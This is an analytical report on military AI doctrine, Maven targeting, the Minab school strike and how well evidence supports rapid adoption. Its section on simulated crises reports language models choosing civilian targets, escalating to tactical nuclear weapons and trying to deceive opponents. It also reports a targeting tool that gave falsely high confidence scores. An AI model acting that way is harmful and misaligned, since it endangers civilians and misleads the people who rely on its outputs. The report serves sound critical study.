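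GAO's findings on staffing do not depend on the sample. The Pentagon authorised ten posts in 2023 for the division that promotes Responsible AI. Only three were filled in February 2026, and GAO thought the Pentagon unlikely to fill the rest. Officials in the survey said that better access to experts would help them. GAO recommended that the CDAO address the shortage and define roles in the forum where organisations discuss these problems. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on AI, which suggests that the auditors do not fully trust the Pentagon to act on recommendations it accepts.

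Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets are in a memo, not a department instruction. A project manager with a deadline from the secretary of defense and six tenets from a five-year-old memo will probably put the deadline first. The January strategy also changed what "Responsible AI" means. Its section on this requires models that are objective and free of suppliers' limits on lawful military use, and orders the CDAO to bring existing AI policy into line. The strategy does not cancel the 2021 tenets, so managers have to work out for themselves how the two fit together.

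The organisations in charge also keep changing. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the CDAO down a level, from the deputy secretary to an under secretary. A press release carried by Soldier Systems Daily (2026) describes a Super Intelligence Office that now supports Maven and promises an "SI-First" military. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in July Hegseth ordered a single manager for the whole portfolio of uncrewed systems. In September he announced a command for autonomous warfare, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo has since set deadlines for creating it. A single command could write one set of methods for all the services, but someone will first have to decide whether its doctrine or a service's own takes precedence.

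### Britain, NATO and Australia

Britain has made more of its guidance binding. The Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. A joint service publication has a directive part, which British forces and officials must follow, and a guidance part, which explains how. JSP 936 applies to AI in offices and software as well as in weapons, so it covers the decision-support systems that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. From a system's first design until its retirement, teams must assess ethical risks and keep evidence that it is safe. Each major defence organisation appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer to answer for this.

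A named officer is an advantage over a memo, because somebody's career depends on the result. But JSP 936 is mainly about how to develop, buy and manage AI, and it does not teach a brigade commander when to trust a recommendation. Britain's 2022 policy on the weapons themselves rules out any that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as flexible as the American one.

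NATO's members adopted six principles of responsible use in October 2021 and kept them when they revised the alliance's AI strategy in 2024. The principles are a political commitment, and each country decides how to carry them out. They overlap heavily with the American and British ones:

| Idea | United States (2020) | NATO (2021) | Britain (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People answer for the results | Responsible | Responsibility and accountability | Responsibility |
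| People can understand how the system works | Traceable | Explainability and traceability | Understanding |
| The system works as intended | Reliable | Reliability | Reliability |
| Developers reduce unwanted bias | Equitable | Bias mitigation | Bias and harm mitigation |
| People can detect failures and switch the system off | Governable | Governability | No separate principle |
| Use follows national and international law | No separate principle | Lawfulness | No separate principle |
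| Developers consider the effects on people | No separate principle | No separate principle | Human-centricity |

The blank areas matter little, since all three require lawful use elsewhere in their policies. Agreement on principles should make it easier for allies to share systems, but it does not settle what happens in a joint headquarters when an American system recommends a target and a British officer, working under different rules, has a minute to decide whether to approve it.

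An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, describes the same gap from a commander's point of view. It considers an attack in which AI writes the recommendation and the whole decision takes less than 90 seconds, and finds that published Australian doctrine does not yet set a standard for the commander to meet. Without one, an investigator would have to decide after the event whether a commander who approved a bad recommendation was careless or had done everything possible in the time.

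### What China publishes

Chinese officers have written about "intelligentized" warfare for about a decade. The term describes a third stage of military development, after mechanisation and "informatisation", the networking of forces. In this stage AI helps with sensing, decisions and the control of uncrewed forces, and the side with the better algorithms can act first. China's 2019 defence white paper said such warfare was approaching, and in 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party congress to speed up development of uncrewed and intelligent combat capabilities.

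These texts also differ in authority. Xi's speeches and the white paper set direction for the armed forces but give no methods. *Science of Military Strategy* is a textbook from the National Defense University in Beijing that discusses military competition over AI, but it is not an order. Articles in the military press are often one officer's opinion. The actual doctrine is secret. In November 2020 China introduced a trial outline for joint operations, which sits at the top of its system of combat regulations, but did not publish the text.

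Foreign analysts therefore have to be careful with comparisons. Chinese articles about swarms and machine-speed command are closer to essays in American military journals than to a US joint publication. They show what Chinese officers are thinking about, but not what Chinese units practise. In 2017 one of these officers, Chen Hanghui, described a coming "singularity" on the battlefield, when combat would move too fast for human minds to follow. Sputnik's account of the American targeting doctrine contains much the same argument. Each side can point to the other's writing as a reason to hurry, even if neither has made such a system work.

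Chinese diplomats have been more specific about limits. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, China said that states should prohibit "unacceptable" ones, which it described as lethal, free of human intervention for the whole mission, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate in their effects, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be prohibited, the ban would cover very few, since commanders would seldom want a weapon that nobody could stop. A drone that selects its own targets but accepts an order to return would then be outside the ban. The American directive would normally require senior approval for the same drone, although the United States has not supported a treaty to ban such weapons.

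## What have experiments and combat shown about military AI so far?

Public evidence about military AI is strongest on speed. In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, US forces used AI to help attack more than 1,000 targets in a day, and in US Air Force experiments software drew up plans in seconds. Much less is public about how often the software is wrong or how often people catch its mistakes. Most of the favourable figures come from people who build, run or use the systems. The quality of the evidence also depends on whether the software is finding targets, helping staffs plan or playing war games.

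### Maven, from exercise to permanent programme

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 because it had far more drone video than analysts could watch. The main product is the Maven Smart System, software from the data company Palantir. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the system puts satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on one map and draws a yellow box around anything it classifies as a possible target. A user can then compare the aircraft or guns within reach, order a strike and watch the result. Staff used to need eight or nine separate systems for this.

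The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed the software in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began in 2020. In the fourth, in 2021, the Corps used AI to search 7,200 square kilometres between Virginia and Georgia for practice targets. Bad weather stopped the crews from dropping the two planned bombs. According to Army Times' *Army’s ‘Scarlet Dragon’ uses AI with Navy, Air Force and Marine assets*, the Corps said it had cut the time to move data from sensor to weapon by nearly half since the first event, but officials would not give the actual times.

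The best-known result comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). A targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. Probasco's team watched one development exercise and interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, many of whom had helped build the system. The two cells worked on different problems. The 2003 cell faced a real enemy and used older satellites and networks, so some of the gain may come from 20 years of other improvements. A stronger test would run the same scenario with and without Maven and measure both the time taken and the number of wrong targets.

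In Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. In 2021, an experimental Air Force targeting tool was right about 25 per cent of the time but gave a confidence score of 90 per cent, so a reviewer who relied on that score would have been badly misled.

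Maven has probably improved since then, and even the older version could be useful. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Without software, nobody would look at most of them. A tool that is wrong 40 per cent of the time can help decide where analysts should look first, but it is a poor way to confirm a target before a missile strike.

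In a memo on 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a programme of record, or permanent programme, which secured its long-term funding. He also moved it to the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office. The Pentagon then asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in the 2027 fiscal year. The war with Iran had started nine days before Feinberg's order, so no one could yet have studied how Maven performed in it.

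### What the strike numbers from Iran measure

In a written statement to Congress in May, Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, described Maven's part in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, credits Maven and a related data platform with helping US forces strike more than 13,000 targets and cutting targeting times "from days into seconds". He considers it settled that such warfare works, and says the question now is how to extend it to the Pentagon's three million people.

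Stanley's office owns Maven, and his statement gives no count of wrong targets or wasted strikes. Retired General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the Corps during Scarlet Dragon and later led US forces in the Middle East, has also praised the system, which he helped to build. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, quotes him as saying that it could handle more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours. Tech Brew reports a similar claim by Israel's former chief of staff that an AI system used in Gaza could generate about 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 per year previously.

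CSIS calls the first day's total in Iran a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The software was only one reason for the increase. US Central Command, the headquarters for the region, had been listing fixed Iranian targets for decades, and the total also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were ready. AI probably helped more with ranking known sites, matching them with weapons and finding moving targets than with discovering 1,000 new ones.

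### The strike on the Minab school

On the morning of 28 February, the first day of the war, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had hit it with two cruise missiles and killed 157 people, 123 of them children. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A preliminary US military inquiry also found American forces responsible, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). In June President Trump still said he did not think the United States had done it.

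The original mistake is fairly well understood. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) explains that the building had been part of a Revolutionary Guard base until Iran fenced it off and turned it into a school more than a decade ago. A US official said one analyst had recognised it as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but the people who prepared the targets did not know this. According to The Decoder, investigators found that the analyst's 2019 note had gone unseen and that the systems involved did not exchange information.

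The Pentagon had also lost many of the people who might have caught the error. Hegseth had cut the office that worked on the Pentagon's lists of protected sites, and a former official there told the Associated Press that the lists were well known to be out of date. Air Force Times reports that Central Command's civilian-casualty team had shrunk from ten people to one.

Accounts of AI's role in the strike on a school in Iran have changed since the spring. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error (*U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, republished by the Oman Observer). Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, drew the same conclusion from former officers and other, mostly unnamed, sources. Albergotti argued that AI might have prevented the strike by comparing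 old and new satellite images or finding the school's website.

In October, however, Bloomberg published a more complicated account from people involved in the internal review. According to EconoTimes' summary, military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended it among the sites to attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff had placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations, and civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

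The two accounts are compatible. People left an outdated label in the records, and Maven may then have passed it on in a form that staff found convincing, without malfunctioning. But Bloomberg's sources are anonymous, and the public does not know whether Maven selected the site or only ranked one already on a list, how long anyone spent reviewing it, or whether a slower process would have caught the mistake. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

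The Pentagon's report could answer some of these questions. According to KEYT, lawmakers say that the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since. By late October the Pentagon had not announced a release date. In 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility less than a month after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul.

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has meanwhile tightened its procedures and now uses AI more to verify intelligence. This could work well if the software compares each target file with recent images and public information, but software that only reads the same old records would repeat the mistake.

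### Can reviewers keep up?

American officials say that people remain in control. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Hegseth told a Senate committee. Admiral Brad Cooper, Kurilla's successor at Central Command, said in March that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, in a statement that CSET quotes. Neither statement rules out hurried approvals, which are still human decisions.

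At a hearing of the US House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026, critics said AI targeting may move faster than people can check it, and witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure real control (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university.

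One of the witnesses came from Human Rights Watch, whose *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) had already argued that, legally, a force that chooses a faster method cannot then use the lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. The organisation campaigns for a moratorium on AI in targeting decisions, and its briefing does not measure how well reviewers perform. But the legal point is sound, and the arithmetic of review is easy to work through.

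Suppose a system makes 600 recommendations during a 10-hour shift. One reviewer who takes no breaks has one minute for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, the headquarters needs five reviewers. The table also applies this calculation to some real totals, assuming for simplicity that the work arrives evenly and that one person checks each target once.

| Workload | People reviewing at any time | Time for each |
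|---|---|---|
| 600 recommendations in 10 hours (invented) | 1 | 60 seconds |
| The same 600 | 5 | 5 minutes |
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours, as in Iran | 1 | 86 seconds |
| 5,000 targets in 24 hours, an Army hope | 1 | 17 seconds |
| 1,000 decisions in an hour, an Army goal | 20 | 72 seconds |

The figure of 5,000 comes from a GAO report cited in Slashdot's *US Army Says It Could Acquire Targets Faster With 'Advanced AI'*. The Army had identified 55 targets a day with AI on a recent deployment and thought better tools could raise that to 5,000. The goal of 1,000 decisions an hour is in Probasco's study. The row for Iran shows how many people a force would need to check targets thoroughly at the pace it lists. It is not an estimate of what happened there, since Central Command had many reviewers and had examined fixed targets before the war.

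A reviewer could save time by sorting the cases first. Spending 30 seconds on each of 540 apparently simple recommendations would leave five and a half minutes for each of the other 60. Sorting works only if the dangerous cases look unusual. The Minab site was labeled as military in the records, so a reviewer who relied on them could easily have put it among the simple cases.

#### Automation bias in experiments

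More time may not help if people accept the machine's answer anyway. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, and some received advice from an AI or a human analyst before giving a final answer. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew most.

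The participants were members of the public, so the size of the effect may differ for trained officers. Even so, a short introduction to an AI tool could make staff more confident in it without teaching them when it fails.

In a Dutch experiment, *"Just Like I Thought"* (2023), Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen gave police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They varied whether the advice matched the officers' professional intuition and whether it came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed advice that matched their intuition, and the explanations made no difference.

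These officers did not blindly accept the machine's output, which is encouraging. But such reviewers would offer little protection when the software and the official records contain the same error, as they reportedly did at Minab.

### Helping staffs plan

The US Air Force has compared people and software in a series of experiments called DASH, which began in 2025. Battle managers, who direct aircraft during a fight, had to produce several possible plans for a tactical problem. In September 2025 Major General Robert Claude said that people had taken about 16 minutes to produce three plans, while software had produced ten in seconds. He added that not all of the software's plans were workable.

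The Air Force also released quality scores for a later round. It reported that 97 per cent of the plans from the best software were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the plans that people wrote without it, which took them about 19 minutes. It said the software cut planning time by up to 90 per cent. If the scoring was fair, the software had overcome much of the problem that Claude described.

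However, this compares the best of several tools with human crews in general, and the best crew may have done much better than 48 per cent. The result would be more convincing if independent judges assessed the plans without knowing who or what wrote each one, because the Air Force wants such software and the companies that made the tools hope to sell it. A plan that assessors consider valid may still fail against an enemy who reacts to it.

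Fast planning also creates more work for whoever checks the plans. If each plan has a 97 per cent chance of being sound and the errors are independent, a batch of ten has about a 26 per cent chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰) of containing at least one bad plan. If an officer needs four minutes to check each plan, the batch takes 40 minutes, far longer than Claude's crews needed to write three plans themselves. Commanders can avoid this by asking for fewer plans, but they then lose some of the software's advantage.

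Researchers at the US Army's research laboratory built another planner, COA-GPT, on a language model and tested it in a military version of the video game StarCraft II. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) uses COA-GPT as a case study and warns against judging plans by what is easy to count. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, draws a comparison with the Vietnam War, when American units exaggerated the number of enemy dead to please their superiors. Only 2 per cent of American commanders later considered that count an effective measure of success. The number of plans produced per minute could become a similarly misleading measure if nobody records how the plans turn out.

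Routine planning may be a safer place to start than tactical decisions. CSET examined two possible uses, resupplying artillery units with ammunition and preparing the daily schedule of air missions, which normally takes 72 hours. It expects AI to speed up both, but its case studies considered what the software could do and included no trials. The main obstacle CSET found was that much of the data the tools would need exists only in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

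### Language models in simulated crises

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) compared the language models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 in 90 simulated crises across three regions. Each model controlled countries over several turns and chose what to attack. Drinkall measured how often each model chose civilian targets, which the law of war forbids, and how much civilian harm it accepted.

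All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini. Tolerance for harm also grew as the crises continued, with the average simulated casualty score per attack rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The difference between models is probably the most useful result, because a headquarters that changes supplier also changes its legal risk.

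The results cannot predict what a military system would do. Drinkall tested three commercial models without military training, all now well behind the best available. He also wrote the list of actions the models could choose from and set each action's casualty value. He compared the models only with one another, so the study does not show whether human players would have chosen fewer civilian targets.

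In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models play the same game in place of the human teams. The models and the experts made broadly similar choices overall, but they differed on individual actions and on how much violence they interpreted their instructions as allowing. When the models simulated a discussion among team members, the members agreed far too easily. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the result.

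This is a serious problem for replacing human players with models, because a good war game depends on people who disagree and surprise each other. A simulated Van Riper who behaved like every other player would have been of little use in Millennium Challenge.

Newer models reason much better, but they have not become reliably cautious. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 simulated nuclear crises against each other. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The models also tried to deceive their opponents and predict their moves. Payne designed the scenarios around nuclear confrontation and gave the models escalating options, up to all-out nuclear war, so the percentage is weak evidence of how often a model would recommend tactical nuclear weapons in an ordinary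 crisis.

The models in all three studies also faced no real consequences, and small changes to their instructions might have changed their choices. Such games are better for finding dangerous behaviour than for estimating how common it would be in a real headquarters. A force that plans to use a model for advice should therefore test the exact version it will field, with the real instructions and the officers who will use it.

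## How does the AI guidance measure up to the precedents?

The armed forces that coped best with untried technology tended to test it against opponents who could win, measure its errors honestly, and have its users work alongside the engineers. They also passed results to the people who wrote manuals, kept old methods until the new ones worked, and let outsiders check the evidence. Hardly any did all six. The table compares current American guidance on AI with these practices.

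| Test | Precedent | Closest provision | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opposing force is free to win | Fleet Problems; Millennium Challenge as a warning | Testers must attack the AI itself | Partly met |
| Testers measure error in realistic conditions | The Mark 14 torpedo as a warning | Test data that developers never see | Met on paper for older kinds of AI, not for language models |
| Operators and engineers work together | Biggin Hill and Bawdsey | "Continuous field experimentation" | Met |
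| Results have a route into doctrine | The helicopter division as a warning | AI Integration Leads and quarterly reports | Partly met |
| The force keeps old capabilities until the new one works | German tank divisions; the Pentomic division as a warning | Return to an earlier software version | Not met |
| Others can challenge the evidence | The Butt Report | Internal measures and outside audits | Mostly not met |

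### Opponents and errors

The January strategy's Swarm Forge project looks for ways of fighting "with and against" AI, so it at least assumes that the enemy will have AI too. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI, is more specific and requires testers to try to deceive the system, corrupt its data and extract information from it. The department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) also covers adversarial testing, but it is only advisory. Rules like the manual's would have helped in 1997, when the opposing force had orders not to jam or hack the digital brigade's network.

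However, these provisions deal with attacks on software. None of the published documents requires the organisers of an exercise to leave the opposing force free to beat a headquarters that uses AI, or to record the limits they impose. Both rules would fit in the CDAO's criteria for good experiments.

Plummer describes a test in which marines hid inside a cardboard box and approached an autonomous weapon without its sensors detecting them. He gives no date, and newer software may well detect people hidden this way. But a fixed set of test images would probably not have included a moving box, which the marines thought of because they were trying to win.

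The manual's rules on measuring error are good. Testers keep a data set that the developers never see, which has to resemble real operations and include examples unlike the training data. Testers also assess whether users notice when the system behaves unexpectedly, and the programme manager has to define what will trigger new tests after fielding. This last rule matters because a well-tested machine can still fail when its crew trusts it too much. In 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) points out that the Patriot was a mature system that had one narrow job and had been tested for decades.

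But the manual, as issued in December 2024, does not apply to generative AI, which includes language models. The Pentagon has promised to update it once test procedures for such systems mature. Its strictest testing rules therefore cover software that recognises vehicles in images, but not the chatbots on GenAI.mil or most AI agents. This gap could be filled by the standard test methods that the White House ordered in June, which were due on 3 October. Officials review them before any publication, so outsiders may not see them for some time.

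The Pentagon also has fewer people to do the testing. According to Kane and Chaudhry, Hegseth cut the staff of its operational test office by about half in May 2025, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. Congress had authorised a testing "sandbox", an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee for AI, but by August 2026 the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST, the civilian standards agency, will grade models on exclusive data. That should make it harder for developers to train for the test, but the grades are unlikely to show how well a model performs military tasks such as finding a camouflaged missile launcher.

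Hegseth sees testing partly as an obstacle. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying that barriers in areas such as testing are "now treated as operational risks". He has a point, because a slow test can leave troops without a tool that would have saved lives, but skipping a test is also an operational risk.

### From field trials to manuals

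The strategy's greatest strength is its commitment to field trials. It tells officials to put AI in operators' hands, gather feedback "within days not years" and send out improvements quickly. This is close to how Reeves's pilots worked on Langley and how Ukrainian units improve their drones. Plummer, who opposes much of the current rush, also wants more field trials, partly because they reveal faults before the Pentagon commits to a purchase.

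Operators can say that a tool is slow or confusing, but like British bomber crews in 1941, they cannot report errors they did not notice. The strategy does not address this weakness in user feedback. To find these errors, an engineer in a modern headquarters needs a separate record of the right answers, like the one the scientists at Bawdsey had.

Government testers often work for a different organisation from the developers, and *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) argues that this makes many of AI researchers' methods inadequate for Pentagon programmes. The testing manual tries to solve this through contracts that give testers access to the training data and the model's internal parameters, but commercial AI companies may be unwilling to hand over either.

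The strategy's AI Integration Leads and quarterly reports provide more of a way to get results into doctrine than the 11th Air Assault Division had. But the reports go to Hegseth rather than to the people who write manuals, and nobody has a deadline for turning a result into doctrine or into tactics, techniques and procedures. The U.S. Air Force invites comments through a link on its doctrine note's web page, which is useful but depends on readers choosing to comment.

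Even a joint doctrine note, the quickest routine option, may be too slow for advice about a particular model. A note normally takes 100 days, and under the 30-day rule a headquarters could receive several new models in that time. Notes and manuals should therefore focus on what changes less often, such as which decisions AI may influence and who checks them. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, recommend that doctrine define where and how AI informs or speeds up a commander's decisions.

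### Fallbacks and outside checks

No published provision tells forces to keep an old capability until its AI replacement has been proven, and the Department of War strategy tells them to "put aside legacy approaches to combat". The testing manual does support returning to an earlier software version if a new one causes trouble. This is an advantage over the Pentomic division, because the Army could not restore an infantry battalion as quickly.

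Going back to an earlier version of the AI will not help if both versions have the same flaw or the enemy has cut the network. Staff would then have to do the work themselves. If a force had used Maven to shrink a targeting cell from 2,000 people to 20, it could not get the other 1,980 back in time. Regular exercises with the AI switched off would show how much skill staff had kept, but a commander who held them could face the budget review that the strategy threatens for exercises without meaningful AI.

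Outside scrutiny is also limited. The strategy promises "transparent metrics for results", but the monthly reports go to senior Pentagon officials. Congress can order audits, and a provision in a Senate report led to GAO's October review. Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody, inside or outside the programme, can say how many of Maven's identifications in the Iran campaign were correct. They cannot rule out a classified record, but if one exists, it has not informed public debate.

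Kane and Chaudhry also report that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for demonstrating the strategy's seven projects and made no statement about their status. However, *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) reports that one of them was launched in June, though a launch does not provide test results.

*AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) proposes an easy improvement, which is to record the time, model version, confidence threshold and supporting evidence with every recommendation that involves AI. An investigator could then compare the recommendation with what was at the target, as David Butt did with bomber crews' reports. Such a record might have shown whether Maven selected the school at Minab or only ranked a site already on a list.

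### Should the Pentagon reorganise around AI yet?

In December 2025 Plummer asked the secretary of defense to slow down any proposal to reorganise the armed forces around AI until operators trusted and understood the tools. He recommended using AI immediately for intelligence analysis, logistics, training and administration. He also wanted Congress to pay for better computer systems, and wanted an independent team to try to break any AI before it entered a kill chain.

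The Pentagon has since gone in the other direction with its new Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent reports that the command is due to start operating by 1 October 2027, and that the planning team was to instruct the services on career fields for robotics by 4 December 2026. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the team's memo, Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

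Creating the command is a smaller gamble than the Pentomic division was. The command will manage uncrewed systems, which have been used in combat far more than most military AI, and creating it does not by itself abolish any fighting unit. The new careers could also give specialists a path to promotion, which Rosen considers essential. The risk will grow if the services start cutting crewed units because they expect the command to succeed.

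Supporters of speed argue that a force learns little about AI by waiting, and that China will not wait. In GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, Pentagon under secretary Emil Michael says that "speed defines victory in the AI era". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reads the June memorandum as shifting the priority from governance to speed. The memorandum makes assurance one of its four pillars but sets aside no funding for it.

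The argument about learning is strong for trials but much weaker for reorganisation, because a force can learn from a trial without changing its structure. Learning also depends on keeping records. A headquarters that fields ten models in a year and never counts their mistakes may learn less than one that tests two carefully. The argument about rivals is harder to judge because Chinese doctrine is secret. Britain's loss of its lead in carriers shows that delay can do harm, but fear of falling behind can also distort decisions. Annett and Giordano support integrating AI into the armed forces but warn that competition can make institutions less willing to tolerate thorough evaluation.

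Some work tries to reconcile the two sides. Jin (2025) sets out a framework for AI assurance meant to get useful systems to troops quickly without missing critical risks. Kane and Chaudhry think the Pentagon was overdue to remove many of the barriers it did, and that it now has to build up the staff and equipment for testing. Plummer could accept most of this. His main disagreement with Hegseth is over how much proof should come before a change that is hard to reverse.

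#### Are the claims about AI's limits out of date?

Plummer doubted that tools built for commercial use would transfer smoothly to targeting. Within three months US forces were using Maven, with a commercial language model, to help choose targets in Iran. The campaign showed that AI could help in a real war, though against an enemy that seems to have done little to deceive the AI. Lindsay had warned in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) that commercial success may be a poor guide to performance in war. That warning still applies to a war against an opponent who can jam sensors and plant false data.

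Plummer also wrote that language models invent facts with great confidence. They still do, but some of the figures cited are too pessimistic about current models. Kane and Chaudhry cite the 2025 HalluLens benchmark, on which models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. That benchmark tests recall, whereas a staff tool can look up the answer in a database. The best software in the Air Force's planning experiments produced valid plans 97 per cent of the time. Plummer's description of AI is therefore more out of date than his advice, which depends less on how capable the models are than on whether anyone has measured their errors against a determined enemy.

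Owen Daniels's older essay for CSET also needs correcting. It said that AI was unlikely to reshape military affairs soon, and that neither the United States nor China had changed its military organisations because of it. The new command has made the second point out of date. The essay also lists signs of a coming revolution, including dependable test methods and new doctrine that incorporates AI. New doctrine has begun to appear, but nobody has yet published a dependable way to test language models for combat, so the American military is reorganising before one of the main signs has appeared.

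### Does AI outrun doctrine?

Kreps argues that AI has changed the usual relationship between weapons and doctrine. Early laser-guided bombs worked in Vietnam but spent years in limited use before they became central to operations, whereas AI can go from the laboratory to combat in months. Ukraine's Delta system, which combines data from drones, satellites and other sensors, received updates within days while units were using it in combat. India deployed its Akashteer air-defence network in 2024 before it had finished writing the procedures.

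Soldiers may not wait for permission to use AI. Some bought their own GPS receivers in the 1990s, and more recently Ukrainian troops coordinated through commercial messaging apps. In September 2024 Ukraine banned one of them, Telegram, on official devices because Russia could use it to track people and aim missiles. Kreps expects soldiers to turn to public AI services too unless commanders provide approved ones.

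However, a technology's first use can come years before its wide use. Maven reached live operations within a year but took nine years to become a permanent programme. CSIS's *Help Wanted* discusses the view of two Princeton computer scientists that AI is a "normal" technology that will spread over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions need time to adapt. The rapid growth of GenAI.mil is evidence against this view, although opening a chatbot requires far less adaptation than changing how a headquarters approves a strike. Doctrine writers probably have little time before a new tool is first used, but more before most units depend on it.

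As one remedy, Kreps suggests common rules under which a high-confidence identification could authorise immediate action, a medium-confidence one would need human review and a low-confidence one would call for more intelligence. Common rules would help allies, who now set different thresholds. But under these rules, the worst mistakes of the Air Force's overconfident 2021 targeting tool would have gone through without human review. Testers would first have to check that a tool's confidence scores match its real error rate. Kreps also suggests giving several units the same data in an exercise to see whether they respond in the same way, which seems safer.

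*The Future of Algorithmic Warfare Part II* (Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo, 2023) is concerned with too little change rather than too much. It imagines a chairman of the Joint Chiefs in 2040 looking back on billions of dollars of AI experiments that only helped each service do what it already liked doing. A related article in War on the Rocks describes commanders who let machines filter information but still prefer to settle matters with each other in person.

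Jensen and colleagues base their story about 2040 on a real case, though the story itself is not evidence. Pierre David experimented with radio detection in France between the wars, but the French never turned such work into anything like the Dowding system. They could not choose one line of development or fit radar into their existing ideas about war, and talented people left for private companies.

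Jensen and colleagues expect real change to force the services to rewrite basic manuals, such as the Army's *Operations*. By that measure, AI brought modest change in the Iran campaign, since US forces mostly used it to speed up a familiar targeting process. The Barrier Removal Board can help a service buy AI sooner, but it cannot make officers question what they use it for.

### Where the analogy breaks

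Daniels, who recommends the interwar carrier as a model for AI, also explains where the comparison fails. The US Navy was planning for one likely enemy, one ocean and one kind of ship. AI is general-purpose. The same language model can summarise a supply report and suggest a target, and success at one task is little evidence of success at the other. Moffett's Bureau of Aeronautics belonged to the service that would use the aircraft, while the CDAO sits above the services, which will develop most of the applications themselves.

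Private companies also lead the development of AI and can change a model for reasons unrelated to war. When an aircraft missed the arresting wires in the 1920s, Reeves could have a mechanic look for the cause. A commander who asks a company why its model made a mistake may get no answer, and the company may not know the reason itself.

The biggest difference is probably how quickly the technology is replaced. The US Navy had the carriers Lexington and Saratoga for more than a decade before the war, so what it learned from them in 1929 was still useful in 1939. A language model may be obsolete within months. Lessons about people last longer, because how many recommendations one officer can check, or whether staff challenge a confidently worded answer, will not change completely with each release.

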